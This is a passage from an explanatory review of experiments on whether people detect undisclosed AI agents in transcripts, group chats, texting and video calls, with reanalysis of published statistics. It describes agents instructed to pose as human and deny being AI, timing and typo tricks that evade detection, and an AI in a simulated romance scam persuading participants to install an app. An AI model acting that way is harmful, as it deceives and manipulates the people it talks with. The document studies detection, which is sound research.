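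Finally, the interrogator may know the person the AI imitates. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages, and asked 20 of that researcher's friends and colleagues to tell it apart from the researcher while discussing a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper. This kept them from asking about shared memories, which would have quickly revealed the AI. Thirteen of the 20 (65%) picked the real person. With so few games, the true rate could lie between about 43% and 82%, so the experiment cannot show whether knowing the researcher gave these judges any advantage over strangers.

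## People who read a conversation without taking part

Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) point out in *Judging the Judges* that many more people read a conversation on a public forum than join it. Most people who encounter an undisclosed AI agent there are therefore readers, who can't ask it anything. Two variants of the Turing test measure how much this affects detection. In a displaced test, people read transcripts of earlier tests conducted by others and judge whether each witness is human or an AI. In an inverted test, a language model reads the transcripts and makes that judgment.

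*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* tested both people and the models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as readers. Both groups were less accurate than the interrogators who had questioned the witnesses, and both were below chance overall. The interrogators were right 64.8% of the time, and the human readers 48.6%. Both groups of readers also judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they judged real humans to be human.

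The readers could not ask questions, which may explain the 16-point gap. They also came from a different population than the interrogators, so they may simply have been worse judges.

### A fairer comparison

Rathi and colleagues repeated the experiment with students from a single population. In the live part, 111 undergraduates played 616 games of up to five minutes. In most games with an AI witness, the AI was GPT-4o following one of nine prompts. ELIZA served as a baseline. Another 50 participants each read 50 of the transcripts. The researchers ran half of the live games, then half of the reading, then the rest of each, so the two parts took place at about the same time. They also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o to judge.

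The last two columns below convert the published percentages into sensitivity and response bias. A positive c again means a leaning towards "human".

| Judge | Humans recognised | AIs recognised | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Human readers | 73% | 53% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o as reader | 92% | 25% | 49% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

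The gap between interrogators and human readers shrank to four points, which is not statistically significant. Judging by the reported test statistic, the true difference could be anything from about 5 points in the readers' favour to about 12 points in the interrogators', so the result doesn't prove that reading is as good as asking. Still, most of the original gap probably came from who the readers were. Readers in the new study agreed with the interrogator's verdict 68% of the time, compared with 55% in the earlier one. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people with similar backgrounds have similar ideas of how humans and machines behave, so they can make better use of one another's questions.

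The persona prompt affected readers' judgments, as it did interrogators'. Readers judged ELIZA to be human 12% of the time. They judged GPT-4o to be human 30% of the time when its prompt only told it to be persuasive, 64% when the prompt made it sarcastic and moody, and 84% when the prompt asked for informal language and spelling mistakes. The 84% rate is significantly higher than the 73% for real people.

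### Asking your own questions, and following up

A reader who becomes suspicious halfway through a conversation can't ask a question to test the suspicion. Someone else chose the questions, perhaps to check an idea about machines that the reader doesn't share. Displaced tests, in which judges read transcripts, have both of these disadvantages. They also hide how long each reply took, and reading fifty transcripts may be less absorbing than a live chat.

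An experiment could separate the two reasons by randomly assigning judges from one pool to three groups, which neither displaced test had. The first group would question a witness live. The second would write all their questions in advance and later read the witness's answers. The third would read the answers to another judge's list. If judges with their own list did worse than live interrogators, this would suggest that following up matters, as long as everyone saw the replies arrive at their original speed. If judges did worse with another person's list than with their own, the choice of questions would matter.

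Varying the quality of the questions would also help. Live interrogators mostly make small talk, and someone who would only have asked about the witness's hobbies loses little by reading another person's questions about them. Rathi and colleagues accept that their interrogators may not have known what to ask, though they also consider that good questions might not expose current models either. The four-point gap therefore measures the value of the questions that students happen to ask. Readers might judge better from a skilled interrogator's transcript than by asking their own questions.

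### Language models as readers

Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test in 1996 to find out whether a machine has something like people's everyday understanding of minds. He wanted the machine to make the same mistakes as a human judge, so a very accurate judge could fail. Most researchers now care more about accuracy, because a model that recognises AI text could warn people about it.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was a significantly worse judge than people. Its accuracy was lower, but its d′ was about the same as the human readers'. The difference in accuracy comes from response bias. GPT-4o called 81% of the witnesses human, although 64% of them were AIs, and a judge with that bias will score badly on such a set even if it has some ability to tell the two apart. The same caution applies to the "below chance" result from 2024.

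Newer models do much better. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave various systems 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party test and asked which witness in each pair was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, reached 89%. The interrogators who had held these conversations were right only 55% of the time.

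Part of the apparent rise from GPT-4o's 49% to 78% comes from the change of format, because a choice between two removes any bias towards answering "human". On the common scale, 78% in a choice between two is a d′ of 1.09, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o on a different set of transcripts. But some of the rise is real progress, since GPT-4 scored 48% and GPT-3.5 only 40% on the same pairs.

A system that could not ask questions did better than the people who had asked them all, so the transcripts contained usable evidence that those people missed or misread. But much of the system's advantage disappeared for the most convincing witnesses.

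| Judge | Correct, AI without persona prompt | Correct, AI with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Live interrogators | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero was about equally accurate with and without a persona prompt, but it picked the human over ELIZA only 59% of the time. Both language models always picked the human over ELIZA. Anyone who follows the conversation can tell that ELIZA is a machine, but its canned sentences lack the statistical patterns of a modern model's text.

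Hager and colleagues caution that the best AI judges are newer than the witnesses, so their training data may have included text from those models. They also note that the interrogators were trying to expose a machine, which probably left more evidence in the transcripts than a chat with someone who suspected nothing. The AI judges' advantage over people may not extend to group conversations. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, AI judges were right 47% of the time and human participants were right 72% of the time.

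### Two studies with the same score

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame tested how well people could identify bots in social media discussions, first with people who took part and then with people who only read. Both groups were right 42% of the time, which might suggest that taking part doesn't help.

In the first study, *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) set up a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to X. They created 30 bots by giving ten personas to each of three models, GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2. Students discussed political news with the bots and one another over three rounds of four days each. The students knew that bots were present but not how many. Each student also had to play one of the personas, using the same description as the bots, which must have made the humans harder to recognise. After each round, the students got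 a list of accounts and ticked those they believed to be bots. The results combine 36 survey forms from 26 people.

The second study, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,095 people through Prolific to read threads from that server. Each reader saw the opening post and first five replies of two threads, and clicked on every reply that seemed to come from a bot. Only two readers classified all ten replies correctly.

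When people tick the bots on a list, every account they leave unticked counts as "human", including those they had no opinion about. The score expected from guessing therefore depends on how many accounts are bots and how many people tick, so scoring 42% rather than 50% doesn't show that people did worse than chance.

The first study's published accuracy figures for each model imply that about 71% of the listed accounts were bots, and that students ticked 23% of the bots and 9% of the humans. A student who ticked nothing would have scored 29%, and one who ticked everything 71%. The students ticked about 19% of the accounts. Ticking that many at random would have been right in

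0.71 × 0.19 + 0.29 × 0.81 = 37%

of cases. Their 42% was therefore better than guessing, with a d′ of about 0.6. They had some ability to spot bots but were very reluctant to accuse anyone.

The second study doesn't state what share of the displayed replies came from bots, but its results still allow a check. Of all the readers' answers, 42% were right and 49% were bots taken for humans, which leaves 9% for humans taken for bots. If a share p of the replies came from bots, readers must have ticked a share p − 0.49 correctly and 0.09 wrongly, or p − 0.40 altogether. Random ticking at that rate would be right in

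p · (p − 0.40) + (1 − p) · (1.40 − p)

of cases. This expression has its lowest value, 42%, when p is 70%, and is higher for every other p. If the displayed replies had the same mix as the whole collection, of which 85% came from bots, guessing would have scored 46.5%. So whatever the mix was, the readers as a group did no better than random ticking, apart from a sliver of ability that rounding could hide.

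| | Students who took part | People who read |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42% | 42% |
| Bots taken for humans, share of all answers | 55% | 49% |
| Humans taken for bots, share of all answers | 3% | 9% |
| Score from as many random ticks | 37% | At least 42% |
| d′ | About 0.6 | About 0 or lower |

The matching scores are therefore a coincidence, and the students who took part were better judges than the readers. But this does not show that interaction helped them. The students judged accounts, each of which could have written many posts over four days, and could look back through the discussion while they answered, whereas the readers judged single posts. Readers who saw everything an account had written might have done as well.

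The same arithmetic may explain why men in the reading study were right 44.4% of the time and women 41.1%. Men ticked more posts, and if most of the posts came from bots, extra ticks raise the score even when they are random.

Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues also asked readers how comfortable they had felt with the posts they took for human and those they took for a bot's. Readers were much less comfortable with the supposed bot posts. The researchers see this as an "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human, and argue that readers can sense machine text even when they fail to identify it. But readers answered this question just after deciding which posts came from bots, so their discomfort may have come from that decision rather than from anything they sensed in the text.

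### Newer models in the same kind of thread

The Notre Dame bots ran on models from 2023. For *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) used somewhat newer ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They showed people a real Reddit discussion beside an artificial one on the same post, with the same structure and length, and asked which was human, so guessing would be right half the time. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 1,205 judgments from 203 readers.

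Readers were right 61% of the time (a d′ of about 0.4), and did better with GPT-4o (66%) than with Llama (56%). Bouleimen and colleagues stress that the 39% error rate is above the 30% often associated with Turing, but it is still below the 50% expected from guessing. The prompt was also undemanding, asking the models to write like Reddit users without giving them personas.

Reading more text didn't reliably improve accuracy. The discussions ranged from one comment to sixteen, and only those with eight comments produced significantly higher accuracy than a single comment. At sixteen, accuracy fell back towards chance, perhaps because readers lost concentration. Hager and colleagues likewise found no simple link between the length of a transcript and how well models or people judged it.

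The 58 most accurate readers most often cited tone as a clue, above all a lack of sarcasm, irony and humour. Several also said the AI comments were too long, although the models had been told to match the length of the human ones. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the models said less than people did in the same number of words.

All the comments in an artificial thread came from the same model, so a reader could notice that the supposed strangers sounded alike. That clue is missing when a single agent joins a discussion among real people.

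## Group chats whose members know an AI is present

Unlike readers of a thread, members of a group chat can test a suspicion by asking a question, and everyone else sees the answer. Researchers have mostly studied such groups through games, which give strangers something to talk about and a reason to look for the AI.

### Two people and one machine

In the Turing Game, two people and one AI share a chat, and each person has to work out which of the other two is the AI. Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues launched it with then state-of-the-art language models in September 2024 at Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology (*The Turing Game*, 2024). On the festival's page about the exhibit, also titled *The Turing Game*, Nessler, Aichinger and Leitner told visitors that the two people had to identify the bot together.

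Players appear only as colours and can write up to 255 characters per message. There is no time limit. Each person can make one accusation, at any point, and the humans win only if both accuse the bot. If either accuses the other human, both lose. Each person therefore has to identify the bot and convince the other person that they are human.

A person who guesses has a one in two chance of accusing the bot, so two people who guess independently will both be right in 25% of games. Humans won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss, according to the fuller results in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). But a human gave up in 25% of all games, and about 12% fit none of these outcomes. Even if all of those count as failures, the humans won 48% of games, nearly twice what guessing would produce.

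The joint score may understate how well individual players did. If both players were right in 76% of the decided games, the average player was right between 76% and 88% of the time. The figure would be 76% if both players were wrong in every lost game, and 88% if only one was wrong in each.

Interrogators in a three-party test face the same choice between one human and one AI, and they chose correctly only 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt. The difference can't be attributed to the shared chat, because the models and prompts also differed, and players of the Turing Game could come back (one played 79 games) and saw after every game which player had been the bot.

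Players also did better in longer games. Their success rate reached about 80% after two to three minutes, or 15 to 20 messages, and did not improve after that. Lewandowski and colleagues take this as evidence that good judgment needs time. But players chose when to accuse, so the short games include hasty guesses and the very long ones probably include the hardest cases.

They also argue that a serious test should rely on skilled judges. One of their three bots, AllTalker, won 24.7% of its games by a simple count, but only 11.7% when they gave more weight to games between highly rated players. Some of this drop may be circular, since players earn a high rating by beating these same bots, but detection rates still depend on who plays.

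### An agent that decides when to speak

Most messages in a group chat are not meant for the agent, and an agent that answers all of them will soon attract attention. In the Turing Game, the decision about when to speak was handled through the prompt. One bot, which played a 23-year-old economics student called James, was told to answer when someone mentioned it or asked a general question, and otherwise to decide whether a reply was necessary.

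Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (*Time to Talk*, 2025) built an agent that decides when to speak separately from what to say, and tested it in the party game Mafia. A few players secretly belong to the mafia. Each day, everyone discusses who they might be and votes one player out, and each night the mafia chooses a victim. Talking too much or too little can look suspicious, so timing matters even when all the players are human.

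The agent runs on the smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and uses it in two steps:

1. A "scheduler" prompt shows the model the chat so far, with the time of every message, and asks for one of two answers: send or wait. If the model answers "wait", the program asks again.
2. If the model answers "send", a "generator" prompt asks it for one short, casual message that suits the style of the others and repeats nothing it has written before.

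The program then waits about one second per word before sending the message, to imitate typing. It does not change the message in response to what others write during the wait, so the message can arrive slightly too late, as people's messages do.

The wording of the scheduler prompt depends on the agent's share of the messages so far. With n active players, an equal share is 1/n. If the agent has sent less than that, the prompt urges it to be as talkative as the others. If it has sent more, the prompt warns it not to flood the discussion.

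The agent closely matched people in how often it wrote and when. It sent an average of 4.3 messages in each daytime phase, compared with 4.5 for a human player, and the gaps between its messages were similar to people's but varied a little less. The content of its messages was less convincing. They averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people's, and the agent repeated itself more often. About thirty seconds into one game, the agent said it was still working out its thoughts, and another player pointed out that they had only just started.

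Sixty-four people played a total of 21 games, which lasted around 15 minutes each and averaged 7.86 players, including an AI agent. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which one. When asked after the game, 59.6% identified it correctly. Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that people struggled to detect the agent, because more than 40% failed.

That conclusion doesn't account for chance. An average player had to choose among almost seven others, so random guessing would be right about 15% of the time, or for one player per game on average. In the actual games, about four of the seven players were right. For a choice among seven, that converts to a d′ of about 1.5, so the agent was fairly easy to detect.

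However, the 59.6% is not the rate for a newcomer judging alone. People played 2.25 games each on average and learned the answer after every game, so many had met the agent before and knew they would be asked about it. Players could also read any suspicions that others voiced in the chat. The 144 or so answers therefore provide much less independent evidence than the same number of answers from people judging separately. But players spent most of their effort looking for the mafia, and might have found the AI more often if that had been their only task.

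After learning which player was the agent, people rated its timing 3.2 out of 5, the relevance of its messages 3.0 and its similarity to a human 2.6. Hindsight probably lowered all three scores, but their order fits the other results, in which people found less fault with the agent's timing than with its words.

### A score that means less than it seems

The experiment in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* involved 17 people and a number of AI agents running on four freely downloadable models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A program put participants into rooms of four, under the names A to D, to talk for three minutes on no set topic. People knew they were taking part in a Turing test but not how many of the others in their room were human. Afterwards they had to tick everyone they believed to be human.

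The human judges' accuracy was 72.1%. The researchers state that an answer counted as correct only if it named all of the humans in the room and nobody else. With three other participants, there are eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time and 72.1% would be a very strong result.

But only half of the judges' ticks went to humans (a precision of 0.500), and they ticked only about two-thirds of the humans there were (a recall of 0.658). If 72% of all answers had been perfect, all these mistakes would have to come from the other 28%, which is possible only if most judges had hardly any other humans in their room.

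There is a simpler explanation, which is that the accuracy figure counts each participant judged rather than each complete answer. Suppose that a share h of the participants judged were human. The judges ticked 0.658h of them and missed 0.342h. Since half of the ticks were wrong, the judges must also have ticked AIs amounting to 0.658h. The errors add up to

0.342h + 0.658h = h

so the accuracy is 1 − h. An accuracy of 0.721 then means that 27.9% of the participants judged were human. A judge who never ticked anyone would be wrong only about those humans, and would also score 0.721.

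Two other details favour this explanation. The researchers report a separate accuracy for each AI model, from 0.641 to 0.741, which would make little sense if each score covered a whole room. They also describe the AI judges' accuracy of 0.469 as poor, although it would be almost four times chance under the all-or-nothing rule.

So the headline accuracy is not evidence of detection, but the judges could still tell humans from AIs to some extent. On this reading, they ticked 66% of the humans and 25% of the AIs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The paper is inconsistent about whether precision and recall refer to finding humans or finding AIs, but d′ is the same either way. The figure is rough because the study had only 17 people, 13 of them from computing.

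The agents in these rooms had no scheduler to hold them back, and each sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each human. Their messages were also more than three times as long. Humans made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the AIs. Length can't have been the only clue, because judges did about equally well against all four models even though one, Dolphin, wrote messages roughly twice as long as the others did.

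### Pupils and their AI doubles

In the game DoppelBot, described in *Detecting AI Impostors*, each AI impersonates one of the human players. Three middle-school pupils sat at laptops in the same room and chatted under code names with three AI doubles, which ran on GPT-4o mini. Each double was given its pupil's name, school year, hobby, favourite animal and a fun fact, and rewrote its messages to match how that pupil had been typing. The pupils knew there were as many AIs as humans. In each of the game's three rounds, they chatted for 100 seconds, then each voted for a suspected AI, and a player with a majority of the votes left the game.

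The pupils voted for an AI 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second. Three of the five other players were AIs at the start, so even a random first vote would be right 60% of the time. Pupils could also easily recognise their own double, because it claimed to be them. Voting for it was always correct, but if all three pupils voted for their own doubles, the vote would split and nobody would leave, so they had to persuade one another to vote for the same AI.

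The chance level also changes during the game. After the group removes one AI, each pupil has two AIs and two humans to choose from, so a random vote is right 50% of the time. After it removes a second AI, this falls to 33%. If the group removes a human first instead, the chance level rises to 75%.

The researchers analysed 215 votes with a statistical model that allowed for differences between pupils. Votes were more accurate in later rounds (coefficient 0.190), on the second day (0.415) and when more players were left (0.616). The last effect is partly built into the game, because removing AIs makes the remaining ones harder to pick by chance. The benefit of later rounds was smaller on the second day, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers interpret it as a sign that pupils had remembered what to look for.

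The directions of these effects are more trustworthy than their sizes. The researchers describe the model as a logistic regression, in which coefficients are changes in the log odds of a correct vote. With 215 votes, the baseline's standard error in such a model must be at least 2/√215, or 0.136, but the published one is 0.107. The coefficients may therefore be on some other scale.

The evidence for an improvement between days is also weaker than in the model, because directly comparing 79.3% with 86.7% gives a p-value of 0.10. The second day is unlikely to have been easier. Pupils had filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, which made the doubles' messages more like their own, and two researchers who judged the full transcripts scored about 92% for both days.

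What the pupils wrote changed much more clearly.

| Kind of message | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or chaotic | 37.7% | 9.0% |
| Coordinating votes | 12.6% | 24.4% |
| Using information the AI lacked | 3.0% | 15.4% |

At first, many pupils were misled by style, and some voted out classmates whose spelling and grammar were too good. Later they asked what colour the wall was, or for someone's full last name. One asked how many people were in the chat, and the AI said six, although every pupil knew that only three of the players were people. Another told the group not to answer the set question that opened each round. This made sense because pupils had noticed that the AIs usually answered it first.

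These questions worked because the pupils had something in common that the AIs could not see. The undergraduates in the three-party test may have had a similar advantage when they asked about their campus. But the operator of an undisclosed agent can put facts about a campus in the prompt, and strangers on the internet don't share physical surroundings they could ask about.

### How suspicion spreads

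When one person discovers an AI, everyone else can become more vigilant. The clearest evidence comes from a debate game. Unlike in the games above, nobody had told the players that AIs might take part. *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024) gave six players an hour to argue about which diet best combines nutrition with care for the climate. Any two players could leave the group for a private chat and then talk to someone else. In each of 17 games, three players were students and three were agents running on GPT-4 and Llama 2.

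The researchers searched the students' messages for the words "bot", "AI", "ChatGPT" and "chatbot". Fourteen of the 51 students who joined these games (27%) identified an agent during a conversation. These students were in nine of the games, and nobody raised the subject in the other eight. The count misses anyone who had doubts but didn't mention them. In the ten games with only human players, there was one false alarm.

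Students identified the agent they were talking to in 21 conversations. In 13 of these, the agent's behavior gave it away. One agent argued against its own messages, several greeted their partner again mid-chat, and one stopped abruptly because it had reached its message limit. Others were too long-winded or formal. In the remaining eight, the student was already suspicious, having met an agent earlier or heard about one from another student. Flamino and colleagues call these students "hunters". They often began by asking whether the other player was an AI. In six other conversations, two students discussed the agents with each other.

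A single slip by an agent could therefore expose other agents that had made no mistake. But in the nine games where someone caught an agent, 13 of the 27 students never identified one. Players could warn each other only in private, one person at a time, and some who knew about an agent did not pass that on.

In a shared chat, an accusation reaches everyone, including the AI, which can then defend itself. The DoppelBot agents' instructions allowed for this, and the agents did deny being AIs, though not always convincingly. One pupil noticed that an agent kept insisting it was the real person, in messages that came faster than anyone could type.

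### What a group adds and takes away

The four experiments with warned groups differ in almost every respect, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Who is in the chat | Models | Time | Chance level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Game (Lewandowski and colleagues) | Two people, one AI | Models of 2024 | No limit | 25% for both being right | 76% of decided games |
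| Mafia (Eckhaus and colleagues) | About seven people, one AI | Llama 3.1 8B | About 15 minutes | 15% | 60% |
| *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* | Four participants, mix unknown | Four open models | 3 minutes | 12.5% if a whole answer must be right; 72% for ticking nobody if each participant counts | 72% |
| DoppelBot (*Detecting AI Impostors*) | Three people, three AIs | GPT-4o mini | Three rounds of 100 seconds | 60% on the first vote | 79%, then 87% |

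A group can improve its accuracy by pooling its members' judgments. If seven people each had a 60% chance of naming the one AI among them, roughly as in the Mafia games, and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the other players, the AI would get the most votes about nine times out of ten. This assumes that people judge independently, which they don't when they read the same messages and one another's accusations. If a confident player accuses the wrong person, the rest may follow, and the DoppelBot researchers warn that their majority rule may have encouraged this. Pooling should work best when people write down their suspicions before they discuss them.

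A group also lets people compare the AI with several humans at once, so its ten-word message stands out among their four-word ones. But if AIs write most of the messages, their style becomes the norm, and a person who types three misspelt words may be the one who stands out.

In a group chat, each participant gets less attention than in a three-party test. Three minutes shared among four participants leaves 45 seconds for each, less than half the time an interrogator has for each witness in a five-minute three-party test. The Mafia agent sent about ten messages per game, more than a witness typically sends in one of those tests, but it sent them to the whole group, and no single player could keep questioning it while a vote was approaching.

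An agent in a group also seems likely to be harder to catch if it speaks less. In the Mafia games, the player who had written the most was the most likely to be voted out. But players were voting against suspected mafia members rather than suspected AIs, and talking may not have caused the votes, since people under attack write more to defend themselves. None of the experiments tested whether speaking less helps an agent avoid detection. Eckhaus and colleagues designed their agent to speak about as often as everyone else, and the AIs in the Turing Hotel spoke far more.

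All of these agents ran on models that were small or are now old, and a stronger model or better software would avoid many of the mistakes that exposed them, including the repeated phrases, the second greetings and the agent that argued with itself. The same groups would therefore probably detect the best models of late 2026 less often. Stronger models should make less difference to how well questions about the room or a shared past work, because answering them takes information as well as skill with language. Whether an agent has that information depends on what its operator knows about the group.

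## One-to-one conversations with an unannounced AI

Unlike players in a detection game, who have agreed to look for a machine, someone who reads a job application or chats with a new acquaintance may never consider that an AI could be involved. A one-to-one chat also has no third person who might raise the possibility, as there is in group tasks with an unannounced AI.

### How rarely people suspect a message

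The best measurements of unprompted suspicion come from single messages rather than conversations. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the version, Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a nanny or a data analyst applying for a job, or a colleague giving feedback on a project. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, but neither the invitation nor the instructions mentioned AI.

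The researchers then gave four randomly chosen groups different information about the email and had everyone rate Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity and intelligence. The table shows the average ratings on a standardised scale, where 0 is about the average for all participants.

| What readers learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
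| Alex or an AI could have written it | 0.13 |
| An AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers disliked getting an email from an AI, but those who learned nothing about who or what wrote the email had as high an opinion of Alex as those who believed Alex wrote it.

Zhu and Molnar use these ratings to estimate how suspicious readers were. If a reader thinks there is a probability p that an AI wrote the email, the reader's impression of Alex should be a mixture of the impressions in the two groups that knew the answer:

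p × (−0.94) + (1 − p) × 0.39

For readers who knew only that it could be a human or an AI, the average impression was 0.13, which gives a p of about 19%. For readers who had heard nothing about AI, the same calculation gives a p slightly below zero, and at most about 6% within the published confidence interval.

These people knew that others use AI to write, but they did not apply this knowledge to the email they were reading. About 46% of them had used AI to write or edit a message of their own in the previous two weeks, and on average they guessed that 42% of Americans had done so at some time.

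The estimate depends on readers rating Alex lower in proportion to their suspicion. If someone suspected an AI and didn't mind, their suspicion wouldn't affect the ratings. The participants also described their first impression of Alex in their own words, and counting how many mentioned AI would be a more direct measure.

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants, gave the same result. It used different material, including a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. Molnar told Dolan that the researchers were surprised to find that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect others of doing so. In a summary for the University of Michigan, Molnar concludes that most people do not consider that a personal message could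 come from an AI.

Both experiments tested AI-written messages rather than AI conversation partners. A reader who suspects Alex of using ChatGPT for a thank-you note still believes that Alex exists. The messages were also hypothetical and one-way, so readers couldn't pick up on signs such as overly fast replies or forgetting what they had said the day before. The low rating for messages known to be AI-written is mainly relevant to disclosure, as are experiments on telling customers that they are talking to a bot.

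### A week of texting with an AI

People who exchange messages with an AI for a week have much more evidence to judge it by. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated part of a "romance-baiting" scam, in which criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks and then talk them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people over WhatsApp for a study of online relationships, but one of the two was an AI agent. The volunteers agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner for seven days, and 22 of the 32 who enrolled finished.

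These participants had even less reason to watch for an AI than people who are told nothing about AI, because the researchers had told them that both partners were human.

The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and posed as a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. Its software broke long replies into short messages, added small typos and waited up to a few minutes before sending. The software also summarised each day's chat for the agent to refer back to, and sometimes wrote first after a long silence. The agent had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI.

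On the last day, the human and the AI each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (four). Participants also rated the AI higher on overall trust (p = 0.007) and sent it 70–80% of their messages.

Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, reported this result in August as AI outperforming human scammers. But the human partners were people from the university with six hours of training. They also recommended a different app, a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool it had already mentioned on the fifth day. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the same 22 people received both requests. In an exact test for paired answers, the gap is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed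 the AI's.

Some participants doubted during the week that their partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI to write his unusually caring answers, but believed him when he said that he was typing between work projects. In other chats, the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, and participants accepted its apology for being forgetful.

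Asking outright whether the speaker is an AI helps a suspicious person little when the operator has told the model to deny it. Gressel and colleagues gave three models the agent's instructions and put five such questions to each model, asking each question 20 times. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

Gressel and colleagues do not report how many participants had doubts, or whether anyone doubted the human partner. The experiment therefore shows that some participants became suspicious without prompting and that their suspicion usually faded, but it provides no hit rate or false alarm rate.

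### Why 20 out of 22 got it right afterwards

After the trust questions, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 participants chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9 for a choice between two options.

Gressel and colleagues find this puzzling in people who had trusted the AI so much. They suggest that the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was foreseeable. On this view, participants looked back at oddities they had explained away and now saw them as obvious signs of a machine.

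That can explain why the oddities seemed so telling afterwards, but not why participants chose the right partner. The researchers had not yet told them which one was the AI, and a person searching a week of messages for signs of a machine could find some in a human's too. So the conversations must have contained real evidence, which most participants didn't use until they had a reason to.

The announcement may also have helped, because it described the AI as designed to build trust, and many participants had one partner who was noticeably more attentive than the other.

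The 91% is therefore closer to a three-party test result than to a measure of what people notice in daily life. A real target of such a scam has no second partner for comparison, and nobody tells them that a machine is involved.

Hindsight distorts people's answers about their own past state of mind more than their answers to "Which partner was the AI?", because hindsight alone can't supply the right answer to that question. Later in the survey, the researchers named the AI and then asked participants whether they had been convinced that it was human. Someone who had felt a moment's doubt on the third day might later remember it as a firm suspicion, and nobody can check the answer.

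### Video calls

The most striking figures for unannounced AI come from an unsafe type of question. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 video calls between paid volunteers and AI agents with artificial faces and voices. The agents had instructions to pass as human. The volunteers expected a "study representative" to lead them through a simple task, such as a friendly chat, a mock job interview or planning a birthday party, and nobody had told them the representative would be an AI. They had to stay on the call for at least ten minutes.

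Afterwards, they answered a question about how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI.

| Time until they realised | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 seconds | 80.5% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 13.0% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 2.0% |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 0% |
| More than 5 minutes | 3.0% |
| Never | 1.0% |

Before asking, however, the researchers had told everyone that the partner was an AI. The question was also worded as though most people had realised, with only "if at all" to allow for those who hadn't. A participant who had found the representative a little stiff in the first few seconds could easily remember this as the moment they recognised the AI. Some may also have been reluctant to admit that a machine had fooled them. The answers suggest that people found it hard to say when they had realised. One participant who chose "over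 5 minutes" wrote that the mouth and face had given the agent away "from the very beginning".

Also, none of the calls had a human partner, so the false alarm rate (how often people would mistake a human for an AI) is unknown. Some people might make that mistake with a real interviewer who had a wooden manner and a poor connection, just as most people in Chakraborty and colleagues' AI-free discussions later believed that an AI had taken part.

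Even so, many of Barrington and colleagues' participants probably noticed quickly, because most of the clues they named were visible from the start of the call. The most common was unnatural movement (18.0%), followed by the tone and pattern of the voice (16.1%), facial expressions (11.3%), a face that looked too perfect (11.1%) and lips out of sync with the speech (9.5%). Slow responses and a bobbing head came next, at 6.6% each.

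Researchers can access the recordings and transcripts, and could count how many people mentioned AI during the call. This count would miss anyone who kept quiet out of politeness or to make sure they were paid.

### Why a face and a voice may give more away

In a text chat, the operator only has to make the words and their timing seem human, and can disguise both. Gressel and colleagues' agent had software to do this. An agent on a video call must also produce a natural voice, matching lip movements and an expression that suits what the other person is saying, all at once, with no time to correct mistakes. A fault in any one of these can be enough to expose it.

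Delays are also harder to hide. The system has to transcribe what the person said, write a reply, turn it into speech and animate the face. Barrington and colleagues measured an average pause of 3.8 seconds before the agents replied, while the usual gap between speakers in face-to-face English is about a quarter of a second. A four-second reply would seem fast on WhatsApp, where even a ten-minute wait would seem normal.

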